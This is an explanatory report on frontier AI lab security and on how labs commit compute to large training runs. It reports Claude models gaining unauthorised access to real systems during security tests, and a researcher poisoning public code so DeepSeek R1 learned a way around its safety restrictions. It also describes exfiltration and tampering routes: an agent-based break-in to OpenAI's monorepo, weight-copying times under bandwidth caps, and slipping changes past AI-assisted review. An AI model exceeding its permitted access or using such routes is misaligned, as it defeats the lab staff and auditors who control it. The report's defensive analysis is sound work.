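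Anthropic's arrangement combines the two, with a few people who know everything and many who know one thing. In the example, adding five coordinators who know all ten methods would bring back a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of losing everything. That risk is small compared with the benefit of having people who can see the whole design, so a combination of this kind looks better than either pure form. OpenAI moved in the same direction when it refined its tents.

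### Who gets screened, and how?

The leak rate in the example depends on whom a lab hires and whom it admits. OODA Loop reports that OpenAI has introduced "enhanced vetting of staff", but the summaries of the Financial Times article don't specify what the vetting covers or whether people entering a tent face more checks than other employees.

Rapid growth makes screening more important. In a lab of 30 people, colleagues can judge one another from years of working together, but when most of the staff arrived within the past year, managers have to rely on formal checks and restricted access. OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 employees to more than 3,000 during French-Owen's year there, and by the end he had been there longer than about 70 per cent of his colleagues.

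Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include government-standard personnel vetting in their top two security levels. For a US security clearance, investigators examine a person's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, and interview people who know the candidate. A private employer can't do all of this alone, and US law generally bars it from rejecting applicants because of their national origin. RAND's researchers therefore expect that some measures at these levels may be impossible without government help.

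Even thorough screening at hiring can't detect an approach that comes later. In October 2026 US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A member of the Saudi royal family, with whom he often communicated, had tried to hire him for an AI startup in Saudi Arabia, according to AsiaOne. The charge is unproven, but such an offer could tempt someone who had passed every check on joining. An insider-threat programme, which RAND adds at SL3, is meant to detect such changes in existing staff.

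Some employers also restrict their staff's movements. DeepSeek reportedly requires employees to hand in their passports and no longer lets them travel freely outside China, according to The Decoder. These restrictions make it harder for foreign companies to recruit them, but would be very hard to impose in the United States, where researchers can resign and join a competitor.

### Do compartments slow research down?

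People who know about OpenAI's tents say the tents made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development, according to SiliconANGLE. This is unsurprising, since a team that can't see another team's failed experiments may pay to repeat them.

Two named insiders describe similar problems but blame causes other than secrecy. French-Owen saw three or four prototypes of Codex before OpenAI decided to launch one, and about half a dozen software libraries for the same kinds of routine job. He put this down to a culture in which people start projects without asking permission. Jerry Tworek, who worked on Strawberry and has since left OpenAI, says that research across teams is hard at the big AI labs because teams work in silos with fixed responsibilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* reports that he blames rigid organisation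 charts, and it mentions no secrecy rules among his complaints. It would therefore be wrong to attribute all of OpenAI's duplicated work to tenting.

French-Owen's experience also shows that a secretive company can still move fast. When the Codex team needed experienced engineers from ChatGPT, two joined the day after it asked. The team built the product in seven weeks in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly tightening its internal controls. Those controls may have hindered product teams less than researchers working on new training methods.

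Whether a slowdown is worth accepting depends on how likely a theft is. Suppose compartments slow a lab's research by a tenth, so it loses 1.2 months of progress each year. A rival that stole a method for halving the computing power needed would gain about eight months, at the rate of progress RAND's researchers use. The compartments would make up for the delay if they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by 15 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 8). Both inputs are guesses, and the comparison somewhat overstates the case for compartments, because slower research sets a lab back against every competitor, while a theft may help only one.

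Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the labs' leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. AsiaOne reported that some employees who had warned OpenAI's management about security came to a similar conclusion, though the company says it invests heavily in protection against insiders and foreign states.

The trade-off is harsher at the highest security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication to change how a lab operates. They also expect these measures to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does, because methods come up wherever people talk and write. They accept that a lab might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its methods, which would protect the finished model against leading state services but leave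 the knowledge of how to build it much less protected.

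## How are documents, code and model weights kept safe?

Limits on who may know a secret are of little use unless the lab's computers enforce them. Before a training run, plans and experimental results are mostly in documents, and methods are mostly in code. The new model's weights are created once the run begins.

The best evidence on documents and code concerns OpenAI and comes from five unnamed people who spoke to Reuters in November 2026, the company's reply, and a break-in by outside researchers. The best evidence on weights is mainly Anthropic's own account of its controls, which describes in detail what the company built but not how well it withstands an attack. None of this evidence covers Google DeepMind.

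### Documents

OpenAI has in the past kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, according to five people cited in a Reuters report published on AsiaOne. Both services check a person's account and permissions before showing a file or channel. These checks keep out strangers and, if the permissions are narrow enough, colleagues from other teams, but they don't stop someone who has permission or a thief who has taken over that person's account.

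Slack is especially hard to secure because the plan for a training run is usually spread over months of messages in which people argue about data, report failed experiments and ask for chips. Nobody can sort those messages by sensitivity one at a time, so a lab has to restrict whole channels, and people will still sometimes mention sensitive details in the wrong one. Some OpenAI employees worried that a determined intruder could find crucial information in these messages, though the company says it has restricted access to sensitive work.

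AI search tools make loose permissions more dangerous. According to a court filing, the engineer accused of planting a recorder at OpenAI also used an AI tool meant for employees. He allegedly used it to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives would probably meet Saudi ministers. Someone could search for training methods in the same way.

With an ordinary search box, an employee has to know which words to look for, so a code name hides a project from anyone who hasn't heard it. An AI tool accepts a question in plain language, finds documents that use different words, and combines what they contain. If a lab has 20,000 internal documents and a person needs three minutes to skim each one, skimming them all would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. An AI agent could do it far faster. It could also connect facts that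 may look harmless separately, such as a budget request and a booking for computing time, which together can show when the next run starts and how large it will be.

A lab can limit the tool to showing each employee only what they could already open, but the tool still makes any overly broad permission easy to exploit. The lab can also record what employees ask the tool. The detail in the court filing suggests that OpenAI had such records, though they are more useful for investigating a theft than for preventing one.

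### Code

OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo", according to Reuters' sources. Many software companies do this so that an engineer can change a shared component and everything that depends on it in one step. But a monorepo doesn't isolate projects as separate repositories do, so one account can open a large amount of code.

The people who spoke to Reuters described the monorepo as dense and complicated, which may once have put off some attackers. An intruder had to work out which of a huge number of files mattered, and that took time and expert knowledge of how the company trains its models. AI agents can now sift through code on that scale, which removes much of the difficulty. The complexity was never much of a defence against a patient thief who copied everything and studied it later.

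In 2026, researchers from the security startup Hacktron showed that an outsider could reach OpenAI's monorepo. According to *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026), they started from a bug in OpenAI's public community forum. They then combined two serious flaws, with help from Anthropic's Claude models, to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One of those employees used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, whose working environment had access to the monorepo. The attack took less than 72 hours.

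The researchers stopped after opening one harmless pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only if someone accepts it. They did not read the source code, so their attack shows that an intruder could get in but not what the intruder would have found. They wrote that employees could also connect services such as Slack and email to ChatGPT and Codex, so a thief who took over an account might have reached documents as well as code.

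The attack worked because the agent had an employee's permissions and kept them when the employee wasn't using it. A lab can reduce the danger by letting an agent read only the projects it is working on, and propose changes but never accept them. But agents are more useful when they can see the whole codebase, so engineers have a reason to give them more access than a task needs.

OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories. It told Reuters that the monorepo doesn't contain all of its code or the critical details of its models, including their weights. If that is true, a thief following Hacktron's route would have needed at least one more break-in to steal a model. The claim about weights is plausible, since a company has little reason to put terabytes of them in a code repository. The statement is less reassuring about the safety of OpenAI's methods, because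 OpenAI decides which details count as critical. Ordinary code can also help an attacker by showing how internal systems connect.

Labs have to guard against tampering as well as theft, because an attacker who can change the training code might weaken the next model or plant a hidden behaviour in it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company has tightened its rules for changes to the repositories that contain model weights and security systems. Some changes need extra reviewers, a named team is responsible for each critical part, and engineers must sign every change cryptographically, which proves whose key approved it. With these controls, an attacker can't alter the code unnoticed using only one stolen password.

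These rules don't stop anyone from reading the code, and they depend on the reviewers' attention. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so that the extra checks don't slow its engineers down. An attacker who learned what Claude tends to miss could try to disguise a harmful change as a routine one.

Code review also can't catch sabotage that arrives with the training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text taught the model a way around its safety restrictions, and he never had to enter DeepSeek's systems. Banerjee and Aarne argue that tampering gets too little attention compared with theft, and that no framework exists for it like the one RAND produced for protecting weights.

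Labs also run a lot of code that other people wrote. An attacker who corrupts a widely used software library can get into every company that installs it. Anthropic scans and verifies such components before use. In November 2026 it also said it was replacing third-party parts of its software with its own code, as reported in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). This removes some routes for an attack, but the new code will have its own bugs, and fewer outsiders will be looking for them.

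OpenAI has recently assigned more people to security. In August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Such a large transfer suggests that OpenAI's managers also thought the existing protection was inadequate. On 2 November the company announced a "security sprint" with researchers from Cathedral Systems, an outside firm, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

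### Model weights

In July 2023, Anthropic argued that labs must secure frontier models far beyond the normal standard for commercial technology, and said it was still putting its own recommendations into practice. It described the result most fully in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of safeguards called ASL-3, the third level on Anthropic's own scale. That scale is separate from RAND's, despite the similar names.

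ASL-3 has one part that restricts what users can get the model to do and another, with more than 100 controls, that protects the weights. Most of these controls, such as hardware login keys, encrypted storage and alarms for unusual activity, are standard practice at careful companies. Staff laptops run only programs on an approved list, which blocks simpler kinds of malicious software but not an attacker who misuses an approved program.

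A lab can also block outgoing connections. Most office computers can contact almost any address on the internet, so a malicious program can send stolen files to an attacker. According to The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times article, OpenAI changed this default in 2025 and now keeps internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves a connection. It also introduced biometric checks and stricter entry rules at its data centres, since a person could still carry files out on a disk.

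Blocking connections by default stops a program from contacting an unknown server, but not from sending data through a connection the lab has approved. It also fails if someone sets it up wrongly. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment had let the models reach the internet. Nobody stole any weights, but the environment had failed to contain the models.

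### Two-person approval

An Anthropic employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key and give a reason. A second person then has to approve the request when it is made, and the access expires after a limited period. Anthropic calls this two-party control.

Requiring a colleague to approve requests for temporary access stops a thief who has taken over one account, or an employee acting alone. Because access expires, there are fewer open accounts to attack at any moment, and an unexpected request is easier to notice. Two employees working together can still defeat the system, as can one employee whose colleague approves requests without reading them.

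Automatic access is a larger gap, because the computers that run a model for customers have to load its weights and two people can't approve each load. An attacker who takes control of one of those computers may be able to read the weights without requesting access, so the lab needs a control that still works after a break-in.

### How long would it take to copy the weights?

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computing environments where it keeps model weights. Because weights are such large files, these limits make them slow to copy out. In 2025, Anthropic described the limits as preliminary and called them the most unusual and experimental of its main controls.

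Anthropic gives no figure for its cap, so the following example assumes one. A 2-terabyte file contains 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If the lab caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits (10⁷ bits) per second, copying the file takes

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁷ = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

A thief could shorten this by compressing the weights first. If the lab stores each number in 16 bits and the thief rounds it to 4, the file shrinks to half a terabyte, and the stolen model will probably be somewhat worse but still useful.

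| Cap on all outgoing traffic | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time if compressed to 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole allowance. Doing so would crowd out legitimate traffic and be easy to notice, so a careful thief would use perhaps a tenth of it and need ten times as long. At the 10-megabit cap, copying even the compressed file would then take a month and a half.

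The bandwidth cap protects the weights only if the lab detects the theft and cuts the connection before the copy is complete. A lab that usually needs a week to notice an intruder would be too late at 100 megabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, it would probably stop the theft of the full file but not of the compressed one.

A strict cap is practical for a model that produces text. At about six bytes per word, 10 megabits per second is enough for roughly 200,000 words of answers every second. A popular service may need more than that, and images and video need far more. Researchers also have to move large files between data centres, and a thief could use any exception to the cap to take data out. The cap must apply to the combined traffic through all exits, because a thief using ten exits at 10 megabits per second each could copy the full file in under two days.

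A cap on how much data can leave the network does little to protect documents and code, which are far smaller than model weights. It also doesn't stop someone from copying the weights onto a portable drive inside the data centre, so a lab has to combine the cap with physical security.

Anthropic admitted in 2025 that its limits on data leaving its systems were not yet low enough. It expected that stealing weights undetected would eventually become very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken through most other defences. Setting the limits had already been useful in another way, because the company first had to find out what data was leaving and why.

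### Isolated networks

The strictest traffic limit is an "air gap", which means the network has no connection to the internet or any other network. People carry data in and out under supervision. An outsider can't break in remotely, and a malicious program inside can't send anything out. The people who work there are still a danger, as is hardware or software that someone tampered with before it was installed.

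RAND requires such a network for weights at SL5. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, it cited RAND's view that reaching SL5 would probably take help from the national security community, according to Blockchain News. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and requires Anthropic to set out its own plans in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap".

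The roadmap shows how difficult it is for a working lab to isolate its networks. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive, but it continued with a first phase of research. On 19 October it reported that it had built prototypes of its main working environments under extreme security and run real workloads in them to measure how much productivity its staff would lose. It had not focused on making physical security equally strong.

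Anthropic plans to put some of the systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. These systems are probably easier to isolate than research, because they do the same job every day, while researchers constantly need new software, data and advice from colleagues. Training falls between the two, since a run is long and repetitive but engineers have to step in when something breaks. The roadmap update describes prototypes and plans. It doesn't show that Anthropic has trained a frontier model on an isolated network.

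### Which attackers do the controls leave out?

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, and state hackers who go after many targets without singling out Anthropic. It excludes attacks by states that specifically target the company. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", Anthropic's term for employees who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

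Two-person approval makes theft harder for the employees best placed to steal a model, but Anthropic did not claim in 2025 that its safeguards would stop them. RAND's SL3 is meant to withstand insiders. The ASL-3 report therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had reached SL3, despite the matching number.

Anthropic leaves the most capable states out of the attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop because it expects further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't add much to the harm they can already do. This fits the purpose of ASL-3, which is to keep people with little training from getting expert help with weapons from a model. It wouldn't fit a rule meant to protect the company's investment, since a state could pass a stolen model to a competitor. Here, at least, the published rule follows from model risk. Anthropic says it also protects its other intellectual property, but under a broader security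 programme that the ASL-3 standard doesn't cover.

Labs may also keep model weights on other companies' computers. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including access approval, protection against insiders and regular simulated attacks. It can write these duties into a contract, but it depends on the partner's staff to carry them out.

It remains uncertain whether the controls work as described. Anthropic hires outside specialists to attack its systems, and an early audit produced important suggestions for improving the design. In 2025 the company was still trying to reduce the number of "exceptions and bypasses", cases in which staff or systems could get around a control. Of its employees, 5.2 per cent worked on security or closely related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent it had expected to need.

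Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, made testing and auditing one of five principles for future legislation. He wants auditors to simulate attacks to test how well each lab protects its weights, and Deutscher reports that the auditor could be a federal agency or a government-licensed private organisation. Banerjee and Aarne propose that teams from the US intelligence agencies carry out the simulated attacks, which would also test the labs against the kind of attacker that ASL-3 excludes.

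## How do labs decide to commit money and computing power to a large run?

A lab seldom commits to a large training run in one step. Managers wait for the results of small experiments and de-risking runs before they hand over the full cluster. After the run begins, engineers can still stop it or return to an earlier saved copy of the model. Investors and cloud companies also commit their money in stages.

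At each stage a lab could ask whether the model will be worth its cost and whether it might be dangerous. The evidence on how labs handle the question of cost is much better. It comes from OpenAI's own accounts, outside estimates, a newspaper report based on unnamed sources, emails from court cases, and coverage of Anthropic's stock-market filing. The accounts of preparing a run are almost all about OpenAI.

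### Small experiments and the scaling law

Researchers first try a new idea on small models that cost very little to train. An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so they repeat the test at several sizes and look at how its effect changes with size.

Labs usually measure "loss", which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is the average of −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1 bit corresponds to a typical probability of one half, and a loss of 2 bits to one quarter.

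In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), OpenAI researchers reported that loss falls as a power law as computing power rises, with an exponent of about 0.054. Nearly all later studies that fit the same simple kind of curve get about 0.05, according to the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). With that exponent, ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by only about 11 per cent.

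For GPT-4, OpenAI used a version with an added constant, given in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

*L* is the loss at the end of training, and *C* is the computing power used, as a fraction of the full run's total. The constant *c* is the irreducible loss, which more computing power can't remove because the next word is not always predictable. The exponent *b* is negative and sets how fast the loss falls towards *c*. Since *C* equals 1 for the full run, *a* is how far the finished model's loss will be above *c*.

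OpenAI kept the fitted numbers secret, so the figures below are invented. They assume a $500 million full run and three small runs the lab has already finished.

| Share of the full run's computing power | Cost | Loss in bits | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000,000 | $5 | 4.2 (measured) | 5% |
| 1/1,000,000 | $500 | 2.6 (measured) | 16% |
| 1/10,000 | $50,000 | 1.8 (measured) | 29% |
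| 1/100 | $5 million | 1.4 (forecast) | 38% |
| 1 | $500 million | 1.2 (forecast) | 44% |

The loss falls by 1.6 between the first two runs and by 0.8 between the next two, so each hundredfold increase in computing power brings half the improvement of the one before. If that continues, the next two improvements will be 0.4 and 0.2, and the full run will end at 1.8 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.2. All improvements after that would add up to 0.2, so *c* is 1.0 and *a* is 0.2. Because a hundredfold increase halves the gap between the loss and *c*, 100ᵇ = ½, which makes *b* about −0.15.

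The constant matters a lot when extrapolating this far. A researcher who left it out and drew a simple power law through the last two measured runs would forecast a loss of 0.86, which is impossible because it is below the floor.

Small errors in the test runs also grow in the forecast. If the third run had come out at 1.85 instead of 1.80, the same method would give 1.33 for the full run, so a 3 per cent error in a small run would become an 11 per cent error in the forecast. Labs therefore fit the curve to many runs and try hard to train them all the same way.

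OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its computing power. If GPT-4 cost 78 million dollars to train, the figure RAND cites, the largest of those models used less than 8,000 dollars' worth of computing power. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data, and the forecast was very accurate.

However, OpenAI made this forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run had started, so it can't have persuaded managers to start the run. It was a test of the method and used no partial results from the run. OpenAI may have had earlier forecasts, but the report doesn't describe them or explain who approved the run.

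### Which abilities could OpenAI not predict?

A manager about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run wants to know what the model will be able to do. Few customers care about loss, and a small drop in it may or may not bring a useful new ability.

OpenAI therefore also tried to forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most one thousandth of its computing power. It took the logarithm of the share of attempts that solved each problem, averaged these over a group of problems, and fitted

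−average log(pass rate) = α*C*⁻ᵏ

where α and *k* are positive constants. With invented values of α = 0.3 and *k* = 0.2, a model trained with a thousandth of the computing power would typically solve a problem in 30 per cent of attempts, and the full model in 74 per cent. A modest-looking curve can therefore conceal a large practical change.

This forecast left out the 15 hardest problems because small models solve such problems too rarely for anyone to measure a pass rate. OpenAI sorted the others into six groups by difficulty and recorded its forecasts before training finished. Most were close, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

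OpenAI also named an ability that results from smaller models did not predict. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Models had been getting worse at this as they got larger, so the trend suggested that GPT-4 would do badly, but it did very well.

There is some record of concern about model risk in these decisions. OpenAI wrote that knowing a model's capabilities before training "can improve decisions around alignment, safety, and deployment", and that it planned to register forecasts of various capabilities before future large runs began. But the forecasts it published for GPT-4 were of loss and programming scores, from which a manager could not tell whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Abilities that small models lack entirely, such as solving the hardest programming problems, are the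 hardest to forecast, and a dangerous ability could easily be one of them.

### What a de-risking run is for

A scaling law's prediction holds only if the full run works properly. A lab can check this with a de-risking run, in which it trains a fairly large model with the code, data and machines it plans to use for the full run.

Some faults are so rare that a small experiment will probably miss them. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a test on 128 chips would run for more than two weeks between faults, while a cluster of 60,000 chips would have one about every 50 minutes. Losing a few hours of a small experiment does little harm, but a large run would make hardly any progress if its engineers had not prepared for frequent failures.

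In a video published in April 2025, Sam Altman and three OpenAI staff described how the company prepared for GPT-4.5. The team started about two years before the model's release, when it learned that a much larger cluster was coming. It planned changes to the code and the learning methods together, did large test runs to reduce risk, and aimed for a model ten times "smarter" than GPT-4, meaning the effect of using ten times as much computing power.

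Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said "we wouldn't have been able to train GPT 4.5" on exactly the software used for GPT-4, according to the notes *GPT 4.5*. One difficulty was that OpenAI needed more chips than any single cluster could provide.

Tootoonchian also said that the team nearly always starts a run with unresolved problems. A lab could fix more of them by waiting, but its chips would meanwhile sit idle or do less important work, and competitors would get closer. The summary in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* also emphasises the extensive planning and the unexpected problems.

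"De-risking" here means reducing the risk of wasting a run. In the conversation, the staff discussed failing hardware, learning more from limited data, and whether the gains from scale would continue, but not whether the model might be too dangerous to train. That is weak evidence about what OpenAI considered in private, since engineers explaining how they built a model have no special reason to mention its safety review.

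### Orion

In December 2024, four months before the video, Deepa Seetharaman gave a less flattering account of the same project in the Wall Street Journal. She reported that OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs for a model code-named Orion, and that each had fallen short of researchers' hopes. A six-month run could cost about half a billion dollars in computing power alone. She described Orion as the future GPT-5, but OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

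According to Seetharaman's sources, OpenAI thought it was ready for another full attempt in May 2024. After the run began, researchers found that the training data was less varied than they had believed, which could limit how much the model learned. The problem had not appeared in the smaller runs. OpenAI had already spent too much time and money to start again, so the researchers looked for more varied data and added it during the run.

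The half-billion figure is plausible. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at 1.50 to 3 dollars per chip per hour. With 60,000 chips, 120 days and 2 dollars, the cost is

60,000 × 120 × 24 × 2 = about 346 million dollars.

Taking all three low values together gives 130 million and all three high values gives almost 1.2 billion, though such extreme combinations are unlikely.

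OpenAI's staff said that GPT-4.5 had reached their target, but the model was very expensive to run. At its release, OpenAI charged 30 times as much for input text as for GPT-4o, its main model at the time, and 15 times as much for output. The notes in *GPT 4.5* call the model "not very interesting" and its cost unjustified. A lab can correctly forecast a model's loss and reach its technical target, but still end up with a model that few people want to pay for.

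OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. It had increased the computing power used for training about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT, but it used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. By then it could get more improvement for its money from post-training, which had produced its reasoning models.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* also describes a formal safety rule, under which the company could keep developing a model only if it scored "high" or lower for dangerous capabilities with its safeguards in place. GPT-4.5 scored no higher than "medium" in any category. The rule could have stopped work on a trained model, but managers could not have used it to decide whether to begin the run, because a model can't be scored before it exists. According to the published account, the safety evaluations took place before deployment.

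### Checks during the run

Engineers compare the loss with the forecast throughout training. They continue the run while the loss stays close to the forecast, but if it jumps, they look for damaged data, a failing chip or an error in the code.

Engineers can sometimes fix a sudden jump in the loss without finding its cause. When Google trained its PaLM model in 2022, the loss jumped on about 20 occasions. Each time, the engineers went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the jump, skipped a few hundred batches of data, and continued. The jumps did not return. The skipped data caused no trouble when the engineers fed it to the model at another point in training, so the data alone did not explain the jumps.

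Other faults take longer to explain. During the GPT-4.5 run, engineers investigated several errors that seemed unrelated but were all caused by a rare bug in the function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a widely used software library. That explanation had come last in the team's vote on the most likely cause.

On the assumptions used above, the GPT-4.5 cluster cost about $2.9 million a day. Stopping for a week to investigate a problem would cost about $20 million. Returning to a version of the model saved two days earlier would cost nearly $6 million, because the lab would have to pay for those two days of training again, but that is much cheaper than continuing for months with a spoiled model.

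The pressure to continue grows as the run goes on. In principle, a lab should ignore money already spent and stop if the remaining cost exceeds the value of finishing. But a run that is 80 per cent complete needs only another 20 per cent of the budget to produce a usable model, so managers will accept flaws, such as the data problem in Orion, that would have made them postpone the start.

A lab could use the same pauses to test saved copies of the model for dangerous abilities. The accounts of GPT-4.5 and Orion mention only faults, data and cost as reasons for stopping or changing course. They come from engineers and from people who talked to a newspaper about delays, so they don't rule out safety tests that neither group mentioned.

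### How much money goes into the final run?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running models for users. Only about $500 million, roughly a tenth of the research and development spending, went to the final training runs of the models it released.

This estimate depends on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. The documents also spread 1 billion dollars of research costs over an unspecified number of "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it counted 2 billion for 2024. If only 1 billion belonged to that year, the final runs' share would be 12 per cent instead of 10.

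*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two smaller companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company and period | Computing power for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
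| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remaining 90 per cent of OpenAI's budget paid for synthetic data, de-risking runs and unreleased models as well as small, cheap experiments. It would also include an abandoned Orion run, although that run was meant to be final when it began. Experiments lose more time to waiting and failed jobs than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the money.

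Denain and Wu point out that a company that learns what works from the leaders should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, and three companies are too few to settle the matter. But if a leading lab spends nine dollars working out how to train a model for every dollar it spends training it, the lab has a strong financial reason to keep what it learns secret.

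By the time managers approve a 500-million-dollar run, the lab has already spent several times as much on research, so it has usually decided to build a more capable model before then. A safety check only at final approval would come after most of the spending.

### What Anthropic's filing discloses

Anthropic's 2026 filing gives more reliable totals, because a company can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its revenue in those six months was $16.286 billion. In 2025 it spent $7.3 billion on computing power, more than its revenue of $4.6 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic招股书透露大量信息* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal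 report on a draft of the filing.

Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. These figures combine experiments, final runs and other research, so they don't show what any single model cost. If Anthropic spent $5 billion to $6 billion on research computing and divided it as OpenAI did in 2024, its final runs would have cost $500 million to $600 million over the six months. This is a rough guess, since the two companies may work differently and methods have changed since 2024.

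Spending has continued to rise quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, calculates that Anthropic spent almost 10 billion dollars in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half of the year, compared with 433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about 50 billion dollars for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

Outsiders could learn more from how a lab divides its computing power than from the total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this division as one of three things labs should report to the public. Anthropic expects its own numbers would change if the labs agreed to slow down together.

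### Microsoft's investments in OpenAI

OpenAI could not have paid for its large runs from its own income. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, another $2 billion in 2021 and a reported $10 billion in 2023. Each investment followed a model that provided stronger evidence than the previous one that larger runs would be worth the money.

Microsoft and OpenAI had started with a much smaller deal. Emails released in Musk's lawsuit show that in September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing power for $10 million, and wanted OpenAI to promote its software in return. Musk refused to let OpenAI do this. Microsoft then dropped the demand and proposed an agreement worth $50 million that either side could end at any time.

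Musk came to doubt that OpenAI could raise enough money. In December 2018, after leaving its board, he wrote to its leaders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He was comparing OpenAI with Google, and he worried in this email that OpenAI would become irrelevant.

Microsoft also had competitive reasons for its 2019 investment. In June of that year its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates to say he had become "very, very worried" about how far the company was behind Google in training large models. The email became public, with large parts blacked out, through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Nadella recalled in 2025 that Gates had expected him to burn the billion dollars, though he was speaking long after the investment had succeeded.

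By 2021 OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, and Microsoft's leaders could judge GPT-4 itself before the 2023 investment. Bill Gates, who still advised Microsoft, wrote in March 2023 that he had challenged OpenAI in the summer of 2022 to build a model that could pass an Advanced Placement biology exam. He had expected this to take two or three years. OpenAI showed him the result that September, when the model answered 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions correctly.

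These emails and recollections are a small selection. They concern competition, cost and performance, but other documents may show Microsoft weighing model risk. One term of the partnership did depend on how capable the models became. Microsoft's rights excluded artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. This limited what Microsoft could sell, but didn't require OpenAI to stop training. The two companies also set up a joint safety board to approve the release of their most capable models, but by that stage the money for training has already been spent.

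Microsoft also gets much of its money back as a supplier. According to leaked accounts discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had costs of 34 billion dollars in 2025 and paid close to half of that to Microsoft. An investor that also sells the computing power has another reason to want the next run to be large.

### Newer deals and their conditions

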